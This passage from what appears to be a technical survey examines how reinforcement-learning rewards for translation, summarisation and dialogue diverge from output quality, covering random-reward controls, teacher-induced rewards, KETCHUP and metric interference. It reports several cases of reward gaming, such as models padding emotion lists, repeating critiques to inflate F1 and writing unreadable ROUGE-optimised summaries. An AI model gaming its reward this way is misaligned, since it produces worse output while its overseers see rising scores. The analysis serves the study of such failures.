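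Tests with few seeds are also weak. Suppose a team trains two methods on the same five seeds and takes the difference in ROUGE for each seed. A paired t-test reaches the usual 5% level only if the mean difference exceeds 1.24 times the standard deviation of the five differences. With three seeds, the threshold rises to 2.5 times the standard deviation.

The choice of test inputs also adds noise, which the paired bootstrap estimates. The procedure samples inputs from the original test set with replacement to make a new set of the same size, so some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both systems on the new set, records the difference, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. ROUGE is an average over texts, so the software can resample the scores of individual texts. BLEU is not an average of sentence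 scores, so the software must recalculate it from the pooled n-gram counts each time.

In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models towards the outputs that agreed best with the models' other samples for the same input. They compared this with a slower method that involves no training and picks the most typical of many samples each time. On 500 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the trained model had the higher ROUGE score on 384 and the lower on 116. The mean difference was 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 6.2.

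This interval treats the two systems as fixed, so it does not cover variation between training runs. Averaged over three seeds, the trained model's lead was 4.5 points with a Llama base model and zero with a Mistral one, both outside the interval. A claim about a training method therefore requires several seeds as well as a bootstrap interval.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can completely hide a fall in the metric. In one of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, BLEU fell during training, but the results table shows exactly the starting model's score, with a standard deviation of zero, even though the model's token probabilities had changed a great deal. This is probably because they kept the checkpoint with the best validation BLEU, which was the starting model. Choosing by the metric also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. If 20 equally good checkpoints have independent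 noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of them will look 0.37 points better than it is, on average. Choosing by the reward tends to make a mismatch look larger, because it favours the checkpoints whose rewards are most likely to be too high. Plotting both scores at every checkpoint, including the last, avoids the problem.

### Training on a reward that contains no information

A control run keeps the prompts, the learning rate and the number of steps but replaces the reward with a constant or random numbers. Any change in BLEU or ROUGE during this run cannot be caused by how the original reward scores the text.

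Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran the best-known early control. They took a German–English model with a BLEU score of 30.31 and trained it with REINFORCE on a reward based on BLEU, which raised the score to 30.73. When they gave every output a reward of 1 instead, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward produces zero expected change in the model's probabilities at each update, but most updates still make likely tokens likelier. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Nine times in ten it samples the likely token, and the update widens the gap between the two tokens' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) by 0.2 times the learning rate. The rest of the time it samples the other token, and the gap narrows by 1.8 times the learning rate. A translation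 model rarely encounters the same context more than a few times during this training, so in many contexts it never samples the unlikely token and the larger correction doesn't happen.

Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect. In their translation model, training reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, from 3.45 to 2.82. They suspected that this sharpening, not the reward, had produced the BLEU gain. Their simulations supported this: even after 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. When the real model's first choice was wrong, the correct token started in fourth place or lower about half the time.

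Kiegeland and Kreutzer disputed the general conclusion two years later. In their in-domain experiment, a constant reward added only 0.04 points of BLEU with greedy decoding, against 0.35 for the BLEU reward. When they adapted a model to a new domain, where it had far more to learn, informative rewards added up to 6.7 points with beam search and a constant reward added at most about 0.1. They also found that BLEU gains did not follow increases in peakiness. The two papers' results are compatible if the reward contributes little when the starting model is already close to what training can reach. The control is worth running because nobody can tell in advance which situation a run is in.

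A constant reward doesn't work as a control for GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so every output scores zero and the model learns nothing. Recent work therefore uses random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve accuracy in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

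They traced the gain to clipping, PPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move, which GRPO shares. If the limit is a 20% relative change, a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002, while a token at 0.85 can rise to 1. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce patterns that are already common in the model's output. Qwen wrote out code as part of its reasoning in 65% of answers before training, and that share rose to over 90%.

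Others doubt that clipping is the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model more deterministic, but found that this alone did not improve results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) suggests the model may also have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Most of the gains from random rewards also disappeared on a newer competition.

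Experiments from autumn 2026 point to the starting model and the prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model, from just before and just after a change to more task-focused training data. They trained both on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Since the answers and rewards were the same in each comparison, the difference must have come from the models.

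They also replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

These experiments also show how misleading one seed can be. In the comparison where the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A team that ran only that seed would have reported a large gain from an uninformative reward.

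Lessons from mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, may not carry over to translation or summarisation, so Ichihara and colleagues included a random-reward baseline for both. Random rewards raised the average COMET score for translation from 0.616 to 0.638, about a fifth of the gain from their consensus reward, but lowered ROUGE on XSum.

| Experiment | Metric | Change with informative reward | Change with constant or random reward |
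|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues | BLEU | +0.42 | +0.41 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, same domain, greedy | BLEU | +0.35 | +0.04 |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy, points | +29.1 | +21.4 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, translation | COMET | +0.103 | +0.022 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, XSum, Llama | ROUGE, 100-point scale | +4.8 | −3.3 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, XSum, Mistral | ROUGE, 100-point scale | +1.6 | −0.5 |

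The Llama result is the most useful one in the table for interpreting a run in which ROUGE falls. Training on noise lowered ROUGE by three points, so a fall of that size under a real reward need not be due to the reward. When the same Llama model served as its own judge and supplied the reward, ROUGE fell by 10.8 points. Noise accounts for less than a third of that, so most of the fall must depend on what the judge rewarded. The ROUGE scores cannot establish whether the summaries were worse.

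Like sharpening, a change in output length can move a metric even when the model has learned nothing from the reward. If a translation model's outputs become 5% shorter than the reference texts while every n-gram precision stays the same, the brevity penalty alone lowers a BLEU score from 30 to 28.5.

A control run is more informative if the team also scores its outputs with the real reward. If that reward rises even though the model never trained on it, part of the rise in the original run came from sharpening or a change of format. The control may also move much less from the starting model in the same number of steps, because random updates partly cancel, while updates from a consistent reward add up. The team should therefore compare the two runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model as well as at equal steps.

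### A reward made from a teacher's logits

The teacher-induced reward is a good case on which to try these checks, because its formula shows which texts it favours. Hao and colleagues begin with the way a language model chooses a token. In state $s$, the text so far, the teacher gives each possible token $a$ a logit $f(s,a)$ and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{f(s,a')}}$$

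They assume that whoever wrote the training texts chose tokens by the same formula, with $q(s,a)$ in place of the logit, where $q(s,a)$ is the total reward from writing $a$ now and continuing as well as possible. Supervised training fits the teacher's probabilities to those texts. Under this assumption it also fits $q$, so the teacher's logits can be used in place of $q$.

The Bellman optimality equation then links $q$ to the reward for a single token. It holds that the value of a token equals its immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards. Writing $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $s'$, which is the old text with $a$ appended, so the equation contains no probabilities:

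$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\max_{a'}q(s',a')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(s,a)=q(s,a)-\max_{a'}q(s',a')$$

The last token has no next state, and its reward is simply its $q$.

Adding the same constant $c_s$ to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the training texts cannot determine the constant, but it changes a token's reward to $r(s,a)+c_s-c_{s'}$. Hao and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because the constants cancel when the rewards are added up, except for the first state's constant, which is the same for every text with the same input. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first has a logit of 4, and the second has a logit of 2, the highest in its state. The first token's reward is its logit minus the highest logit in the next state, 4 − 2 = 2, and the last token's reward is its own logit, 2, so the return is 4. If every logit in the second state rises by 10, the rewards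 become −8 and 12, and the return is still 4. The cancellation is exact only if the rewards are not clipped, and Hao and colleagues clipped theirs in training.

Rearranging the sum makes the return easier to interpret. For a text $y$ with tokens $y_t$ in states $s_t$,

$$G(y)=\max_a q(s_1,a)-\sum_t \log\frac{\max_a \pi(a\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The first term depends only on the input. Each term in the sum is zero if the student generated the teacher's most probable token and positive otherwise. For a given input, the return is therefore a fixed amount minus a penalty for each token that differs from the teacher's most probable one, and the teacher's greedy decoding output has the highest possible return.

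This makes return curves harder to interpret. Suppose the teacher's two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A student that samples exactly as the teacher does receives an average penalty of 0.16 per token, while a student that always picks the first token receives none. Sharpening alone can therefore raise the return on sampled texts. Stopping early can also raise it. If the teacher's most probable next token is 20 times as probable as the end marker, ending the text incurs a penalty of about 3.0, which is less than the 4.0 incurred by writing ten more tokens at 0.4 each.

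Hao and colleagues also bound the damage from an imperfect teacher. If $q^*$ and $r^*$ are the true values and rewards, then

$$\max_{s,a}|r-r^*|\;\le\;2\max_{s,a}|q-q^*|$$

The factor of 2 appears because $r$ is the difference of two quantities, and each can be wrong by the maximum error. If every logit is within 0.5 of its true value, every token's reward is within 1 of its true value. But over 20 tokens, the errors could add up to nearly 20, enough to reverse the order of two texts. The maximum error also covers all possible texts, including strange ones that the teacher never saw in training, and nobody knows $q^*$ for real language.

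Their dialogue experiment shows that the reward can still be useful. They trained T5-base, a model with about 220 million parameters, on 60,000 exchanges, derived the teacher-induced reward from it, and continued with reinforcement learning on a million film-subtitle lines without using the replies. BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs, rose from 8.96 to 11.02, and BLEU-4 rose from 3.69 to 4.30. A competing reward trained to predict BLEU reached 10.34 and 4.18. The reward and the task metric can therefore rise together even though the teacher-induced reward does not include BLEU.

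Reward and metric scores can also diverge sharply. Hao and colleagues got those results by sampling from a copy of the model that they refreshed only every 5,000 updates. When they sampled from the current model at every step, training became unstable, and after 1,000 updates most replies ended with "I'll have to think about it". They blame too little exploration. Once the model assigns a phrase high probability, it samples little else and reinforces the phrase further. A flaw in the reward could also explain the result, since a stock phrase is easy for a teacher to predict and so receives only a small penalty. Comparing the return of replies with and without the phrase would help to separate the two explanations. The result would be reward hacking only if the reward is flawed.

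### KETCHUP and a gap of 0.23

Li, Hao and Mou (2024), in *LLMR*, used the same reward to train a small student model from a large teacher. On a summarisation dataset, the student scored 36.42 on ROUGE-1, slightly above the teacher's 36.16. On everyday dialogue, it scored 7.00 on BLEU-2 and the teacher scored 5.57. If they decoded the teacher greedily, its replies had the highest possible return despite their lower BLEU. In that case, a student that kept raising its return would eventually write exactly what the teacher writes, and its BLEU would fall to the teacher's level.

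KETCHUP, the method of Fan and colleagues, changes how training estimates the return. In LLMR, the update for a token counts the penalties at that token and every later one. KETCHUP counts the penalty at the token itself and then only at every K-th token after it. For a 64-token summary and K = 16, this leaves 4 penalties instead of 64 for the first token. If the penalties were independent, the variance of the estimate would also fall by a factor of 16. However, the estimate becomes biased, because when a token leads the student to make mistakes over the next 15 tokens, the update for that token largely leaves out the resulting penalties.

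Fan and colleagues tested the method with FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) as the teacher and T5-base as the student. The tasks were summarisation on XSum, English–Dutch translation on Europarl (a collection of parliamentary proceedings) and school mathematics on GSM8K. The student had supervised training on the teacher's outputs before reinforcement learning, so the row for supervised training gives a rough idea of the starting model.

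| | XSum ROUGE-1 | XSum ROUGE-2 | XSum ROUGE-L | Europarl BLEU | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on teacher outputs | 33.54 | 11.90 | 26.67 | 22.09 | 20.02 |
| LLMR | 35.54 | 13.70 | 28.56 | 22.72 | 25.21 |
| KETCHUP, K = 2 | 36.03 | 13.95 | 28.89 | 22.93 | 25.32 |
| KETCHUP, K = 4 | 35.96 | 13.96 | 28.87 | 22.93 | 25.40 |
| KETCHUP, K = 8 | 35.68 | 13.88 | 28.76 | 22.95 | 25.71 |
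| KETCHUP, K = 16 | 35.31 | 13.68 | 28.51 | 22.94 | 25.47 |
| Teacher | 41.32 | 18.86 | 33.79 | 25.36 | 40.71 |

Fan and colleagues report that KETCHUP achieves a higher average return than all its competitors on all three tasks. They measured every method's return on test inputs with the full formula, so the comparison of returns is sound. On XSum, however, KETCHUP's K = 16 version scores 0.23 points below LLMR on ROUGE-1. This looks like the kind of mismatch they call reward hacking.

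Whether this is a mismatch depends on the return of the K = 16 version on XSum, which Fan and colleagues do not state separately in their text. Their general claim about KETCHUP suggests that this return was higher than LLMR's. But they also write that a larger K does not always raise the return, and that the strong task results for K between 2 and 8 are consistent with the returns. If the K = 16 version also had a lower return than K = 2, return and ROUGE fell together as K grew, and the reward ranked those two versions correctly.

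The choice of test articles alone probably does not explain the gap of 0.23. The XSum test set has 11,333 articles, nearly 23 times as many as Ichihara and colleagues used for their bootstrap. If the differences between summaries vary about as much in both experiments, the margin of error from the choice of articles would be about 0.14 points.

Training noise might explain the difference of 0.23. Fan and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and compared methods with a paired t-test, counting a difference as significant if p was below 0.035. A mean difference of 0.23 passes that test only if the five differences have a standard deviation below about 0.16. Their results table gives no standard deviations, so readers can't check this. The table also can't show how far ROUGE might have fallen later in training, because they selected each checkpoint by its validation performance.

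The K = 16 version trails LLMR by only 0.02 on ROUGE-2 and 0.05 on ROUGE-L, and it beats LLMR on translation and mathematics. The decline in ROUGE-1 from K = 2 to K = 16 is more convincing evidence of a real drop than the comparison with LLMR, because the score falls at every step, by 0.72 points in total. This pattern fits Fan and colleagues' finding that the bias grows with K. A biased estimate makes training worse at pursuing the reward, which is close to the opposite of reward hacking.

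Fan and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to compare each method's outputs with those of a student trained by KL distillation, a standard non-reinforcement method. The judge was given the source text but no reference text, so it could credit a good paraphrase that ROUGE would miss. They ran each comparison four times, swapping the order and labels to cancel the judge's position and label biases. KETCHUP won 73.5% of the comparisons on XSum and 58.85% on Europarl, while LLMR won 69.95% and 56.45%.

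This is evidence that the KETCHUP student writes better summaries than one without reinforcement learning. It is weak evidence about the disputed gap, because Fan and colleagues do not state which K they used and did not compare KETCHUP with LLMR directly. The lead over LLMR may also be small relative to the noise. All the win rates are multiples of 0.05%, which would fit 2,000 judgements and so could mean 500 inputs judged four times each. With 500 inputs, each win rate would have a standard error of up to about two percentage points, and the lead on XSum is 3.55 points.

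This evidence does not justify the label "reward hacking". Even the K = 16 version gained nearly 1.8 points of ROUGE-1 over supervised training on the teacher's outputs, and nothing suggests that its summaries were worse than the starting model's. Fan and colleagues also do not identify any feature of the text that the return overrates. They found a small difference between two trained models on one dataset, which may be a mismatch or noise.

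### Would a stronger teacher help?

Fan and colleagues argue that a more capable teacher would reduce reward hacking, since the induced reward approaches the true reward as the teacher approaches the optimum. The rearranged return gives this some support, because the text with the highest return is the teacher's greedy output, so a better teacher would improve the text that full optimisation produces. On XSum, the teacher's ROUGE-1 is more than five points above the best student's, so even that student still has plenty to learn from the teacher.

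The experiments do not test the claim, though. With only a tenth of the supervised data, Hao and colleagues' results got worse by 6.8% for their method and 10.6% for the reward that predicts BLEU. But they used the same supervised model as the source of the reward and the starting point for training, so less data weakened both. Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison with Qwen1.5 models and again beat LLMR, by 32.28 to 31.61 on ROUGE-1, but they changed the teacher and the student together.

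A much stronger teacher could also cause problems. Fan and colleagues measured lower bias, and generally lower variance, when the student started out closer to the teacher. If a stronger teacher writes less like the student, the K-step estimate could get worse even as the reward gets better. A more capable model is also not necessarily better at scoring the clumsy, half-finished texts that a small student produces, since its supervised training did not include rating them.

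A fair test would train the same student checkpoint separately with each of several teachers, keep K fixed, and repeat each run with different seeds. It would have to compare the quality of the outputs rather than the returns. Each teacher's logits have their own arbitrary constant for every input, so a higher return under one teacher does not mean a better text than a lower return under another.

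## When the reward is the metric itself or a hand-written score

A team that trains on BLEU and reports BLEU never sees the reward and the task metric diverge, because they are the same score. Training will usually raise that score, but Goodhart's law applies because it favours any change that adds phrases shared with the reference text, and translating better is only one way to add them.

### Early warnings from translation and summarisation

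Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained models on human translations and then refined them by reinforcement learning with a reward closely related to BLEU. The refinement raised BLEU but did not improve human ratings. In one comparison, people rated translations from 0 to 6 for two systems, one combining eight refined models and the other combining eight unrefined models. The refined system had a slightly higher BLEU score and a slightly lower human rating.

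The drop in the rating may be noise, so the refinement may have done no harm. Human comparisons could detect large improvements. In one, Wu and colleagues found that their system made roughly 60% fewer errors than Google's older phrase-based system on several language pairs. They had left the refinement out of the models they built for Google's translation service. The reward rose while quality stayed flat at best, so the refinement was a case of proxy failure, but the evidence doesn't show that it was reward hacking.

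In summarisation, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared supervised training, reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone, and a mixture of the two. Five crowdworkers rated each summary for 100 test articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories with summaries. They saw the article, the human-written summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but its summaries were rated the least readable.

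The mixed model was rated highest for both readability and relevance, and its ROUGE score was still higher than the supervised model's. The supervised part of its training kept raising the probability of human-written summaries, which the ROUGE reward alone did not encourage. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom et al., 2019) offers the same explanation, that a model optimising ROUGE may lose what supervised training taught it about language.

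### Outputs that overlap scores overrate

The ROUGE formula shows how a summary can gain points while becoming harder to read. Let $c$ be the number of words in the candidate, $r$ the number in the reference, and $m$ the number of matches. The F-score for single words is

$$F=\frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Suppose the model adds one more word, which has a probability $p$ of matching a reference word that nothing has matched yet. The expected score becomes $2(m+p)/(c+r+1)$, which is higher than before whenever

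$$p>\frac{m}{c+r}=\frac{F}{2}.$$

At an F-score of 0.40, an extra word raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of matching the reference, whether or not it fits the sentence. For example, if a 50-word summary has 20 matches with a 50-word reference and the model adds five names from the article, two of which match, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.42. ROUGE-L also depends on word order, but it doesn't require the words to form a sentence.

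BLEU penalizes loose words more, because they break up the longer n-grams, but it checks order only within four words. If a 20-word translation matches its reference exactly and repeats no phrase, swapping its two halves creates only one new join. All 20 single words still match, along with 18 of 19 word pairs, 16 of 18 triples and 14 of 17 four-word sequences, so BLEU falls only from 100 to 91. With several references, BLEU credits phrases from any of them, so a candidate can earn credit by joining the beginning of one to the end of another, even if the result makes no sense.

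Neither formula gives extra weight to the words that matter most, so a translation that dropped "not" could score 61 in the earlier example. BLEU needs another term for the meaning of the whole sentence, and ROUGE needs one for readability.

### Hand-written rewards with a term missing

A hand-written reward covers only what its author thought to include. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained judge models, which criticise two answers and then choose the better one. They found that rewarding the correct choice was not enough, because a judge can choose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticism in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as a human annotator.

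They first measured this by recall, the share of the annotator's points that the model also made. In a preliminary test, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Recall, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, agreed with 46 of the labels, one more than the next-best measures. But when they trained on recall, the model learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

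The missing term was precision, the share of the model's points that match the annotator's. If an annotator made three points, a model that makes exactly those three has a recall of 1, and so does a model that makes 30 points including those three. The F1 score, calculated like ROUGE's F-score, is 1 for the first model and 0.18 for the second. The preliminary test was a poor guide because its critiques came from models not trained on recall.

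Wang and colleagues switched to F1, added a learned model to predict the reward where no human critique existed, and trained for longer. Late in training, the judge began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became very long. Its reward for critiques rose, but it chose the better answer less often.

Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition raised the reward, but the formula suggests one possibility. Suppose the annotator made two points, and the model makes one of them plus one irrelevant point. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, so the model misses the reward, which requires an F1 above 0.5. If the scorer counts every copy as a match, stating the good point four times raises precision to 0.8 and F1 to 0.62, which earns the full reward. To stop the repetition, they told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

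*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a model that lists the emotions a person shows in a video. The reward merges synonyms, then replaces each word with its group on an emotion wheel, a diagram that groups specific emotions under broader ones. It removes duplicates, calculates F1 against the human labels and averages the result over five wheels. This sensibly avoids penalising "joyful" when the label is "happy", but it also gives "happy, joyful, cheerful" the same score as "happy" if all three words fall into one group.

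The model learned to produce long lists of redundant emotion words. Adding synonyms doesn't lower the reward, and adding a word from a new group raises the expected reward under the same condition that an extra word raises expected ROUGE. At an F1 of 0.68, close to the model's average, the new word needs only a 34% chance of being right.

The reward was missing a penalty for extra words, and Lian and colleagues tried three versions. Each multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the list is longer than the human one. For six words against three human labels, the factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. The last is the ratio of the logarithms of the two lengths and is meant to be the most lenient. However, when there is only one human label, the ratio is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so any longer list gets no reward.

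All three penalties ended the overlong lists and lowered the score, from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The model with the padded lists scored highest because the reward was also the evaluation metric. Padding accounted for little of the total improvement, though, since even the penalized models scored well above the 62.84 of a supervised model trained on the same data.

| Reward | Output it overrates | Missing term |
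|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Matching phrases in the wrong order, or without a crucial word | Meaning of the whole sentence |
| ROUGE | Likely words that don't form sentences | Readability |
| Recall of human critiques | Long lists of criticisms | Precision |
| F1 with human critiques | The same criticism repeated | A check for duplicates |
| Emotion-wheel score | Lists of synonyms | A cost for each extra word |

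### Metric interference

The obvious precaution is to train on one metric and report another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, show that this may not be enough. They define metric interference as the use of the same metric, or related ones, for both tuning and evaluating a system. In their notation, the estimated quality is

$$\hat q=\mathcal{M}\big(x,\;h(x;\mathcal{M}'),\;r\big),$$

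where $x$ is the source, $r$ the reference, $\mathcal{M}$ the metric used for evaluation, and $h(x;\mathcal{M}')$ the output of a system that the metric $\mathcal{M}'$ has influenced. The estimate becomes unreliable if $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}'$ are the same or tend to make the same mistakes. Most learned translation metrics have similar architectures and training data, so they often do.

Interference is direct when a metric is used to choose the final output and indirect when it influences the model's weights, as a reward does. Pombal and colleagues suspect that direct interference is stronger. They tested one case of each, but neither used reinforcement learning, so their figures are only a rough guide for runs that do.

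For the indirect case, they trained a two-billion-parameter model on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen from 10 million at random or by the scores of one of three QE metrics. On each QE metric, the model trained on that metric's own selection scored best. On English–Chinese, choosing by any of the three also raised BLEU, from 21.70 to between 23.07 and 26.16. The filtering probably improved the translations, but we can't tell from the scores which filter was best.

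For the direct case, they used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples several translations and picks the one that a metric rates as most similar to the rest. They sampled 20 candidates per sentence from a seven-billion-parameter translation model. These are the English–Chinese results (for MetricX, lower is better):

| How the system chose its output | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
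|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| Most similar by BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| Most similar by COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| Most similar by BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Choosing translations by their COMET score raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25. Pombal and colleagues note that, by Kocmi and colleagues' conversion, a COMET gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. They think this figure is too high here because COMET was also used to choose the translations. CometKiwi and MetricX also improved, but BLEURT fell slightly, so the other metrics did not all confirm the gain.

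To measure the inflation, they compared changes in COMET with changes in chrF, a metric based on shared character sequences. When they used COMET to choose the translations, COMET scores rose by almost two points on average even where chrF stayed the same. Using BLEURT instead inflated COMET scores similarly, but less. A team that optimises BLEURT and reports COMET would therefore still overestimate its progress.

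Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that some of that apparent inflation could be real improvement that chrF misses, so the comparison with human ratings is more convincing. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose its outputs came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges. COMET gains were also inflated relative to human scores for individual translations.

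Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that predicts the COMET score a system would have received without interference. It learns how COMET usually relates to several other metrics from translations that COMET did not influence, then uses those metrics to estimate COMET for the affected system. They checked how well the resulting system comparisons matched human ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and unadjusted COMET scored 0.8277. Among the strongest systems, the scores were 0.6846 and 0.6775.

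These gains are very small. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from a wider range of systems reached 0.8656 across all systems, but it was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so its advantage may partly be luck. No single metric tried as a replacement did better than COMET, even though COMET was the metric that had interfered.

### A BLEU reward judged by COMET

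In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to translate software manuals while preserving their XML markup, the tags that define a page's layout. They tried several rewards and found that training with BLEU as the reward did not improve COMET the most, which they describe as reward overfitting. Their results tables also include the supervised starting model's scores, so readers can calculate how much each metric changed under the BLEU reward.

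| Direction | Full markup: BLEU | Full markup: COMET | Inline tags only: BLEU | Inline tags only: COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.13 | +0.04 |
| Chinese–English | +1.30 | +0.07 | +4.54 | +0.38 |
| English–Japanese | +0.40 | −0.13 | +1.30 | +0.22 |
| Japanese–English | +0.93 | +0.09 | +1.02 | +0.36 |

BLEU rose in all eight comparisons and COMET in six. With full markup, at least one other reward always produced a higher COMET score than the BLEU reward. With inline tags only, the BLEU reward had the best or joint best COMET score in three of the four directions. The two falls in COMET are weak evidence of overfitting because they are small and come from test sets of 190 documents, and COMET was not designed to score whole documents. If anything, the six rises suggest that training on BLEU often helped.

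### When BLEU is a useful reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for BLEU as a reward, even for general chatbot requests, where it seems least suitable. The paper first tests BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had stated a preference. BLEU, computed against five references written by strong language models, matched that preference in 74.2% of pairs, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with eight billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

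One of their examples suggests why BLEU does so well. A user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One answer matched the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion, and scored 0.18. The other gave wrong figures and scored 0.10. When a reference is accurate and well organised, an answer that matches its phrases often gets the facts and the format right too.

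Chang and colleagues then used GRPO to train three models on 5,000 requests for which the untrained models' answers had low BLEU scores. People wrote about 45% of the references in the data pool, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
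| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised, on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The BLEU reward improved all three models, and the random-reward runs show that GRPO training alone doesn't account for the gains. The benchmarks don't use BLEU, so they avoid the most direct form of interference. The judge might still favour the style of references written by other language models. But supervised training on the same references improved the larger Qwen model much less, so copying their style probably isn't the whole explanation.

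The human evaluation is less conclusive. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B and one from the version trained with a reward model. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of cases, and preferred the BLEU version more often only if fewer than 5% of the comparisons were ties. Neither annotator compared the trained model with the starting model, so the evidence that training improved the model comes from the benchmarks.

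Chang and colleagues also removed stock openings before showing people the answers. After training on BLEU, the model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller Qwen model began 52% that way. The word appears in under 1% of the references, so it would rarely have increased the BLEU reward, and the habit is probably not reward hacking even though it looks like it. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency already present in the Qwen models. The openings could still annoy users, which the human evaluation could not measure.

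The approach depends heavily on the references. When a model with only half a billion parameters wrote them, BLEU matched human preferences in 60.9% of cases, less often than always choosing the longer answer would. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can take many forms. Training was also short, at a single pass through the 5,000 requests. The judge model that Wang and colleagues trained began repeating its critiques only late in an extended run, so a longer run on BLEU might produce exploits that did not appear here.

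## When BLEU or ROUGE falls and the text is better

Training on a reward other than BLEU or ROUGE does not directly teach a model to match the wording of the reference text, so the model's scores on those metrics can fall while its writing improves. This has happened in several experiments with human judges. In other experiments, the scores fell by a similar amount and the text got worse.

### How a better text loses points

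The simplest cause is valid paraphrase. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) give the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something people could see coming. One human translator wrote that the outbreak "occurred predictably", and another that it "happened on cue". A translation model wrote that it "came with announcement", which is literal and wrong. If the first translation is the reference, the second human translation and the model's translation each match it on two of their five words and one of their four word pairs, so BLEU can't separate the good paraphrase from the mistake.

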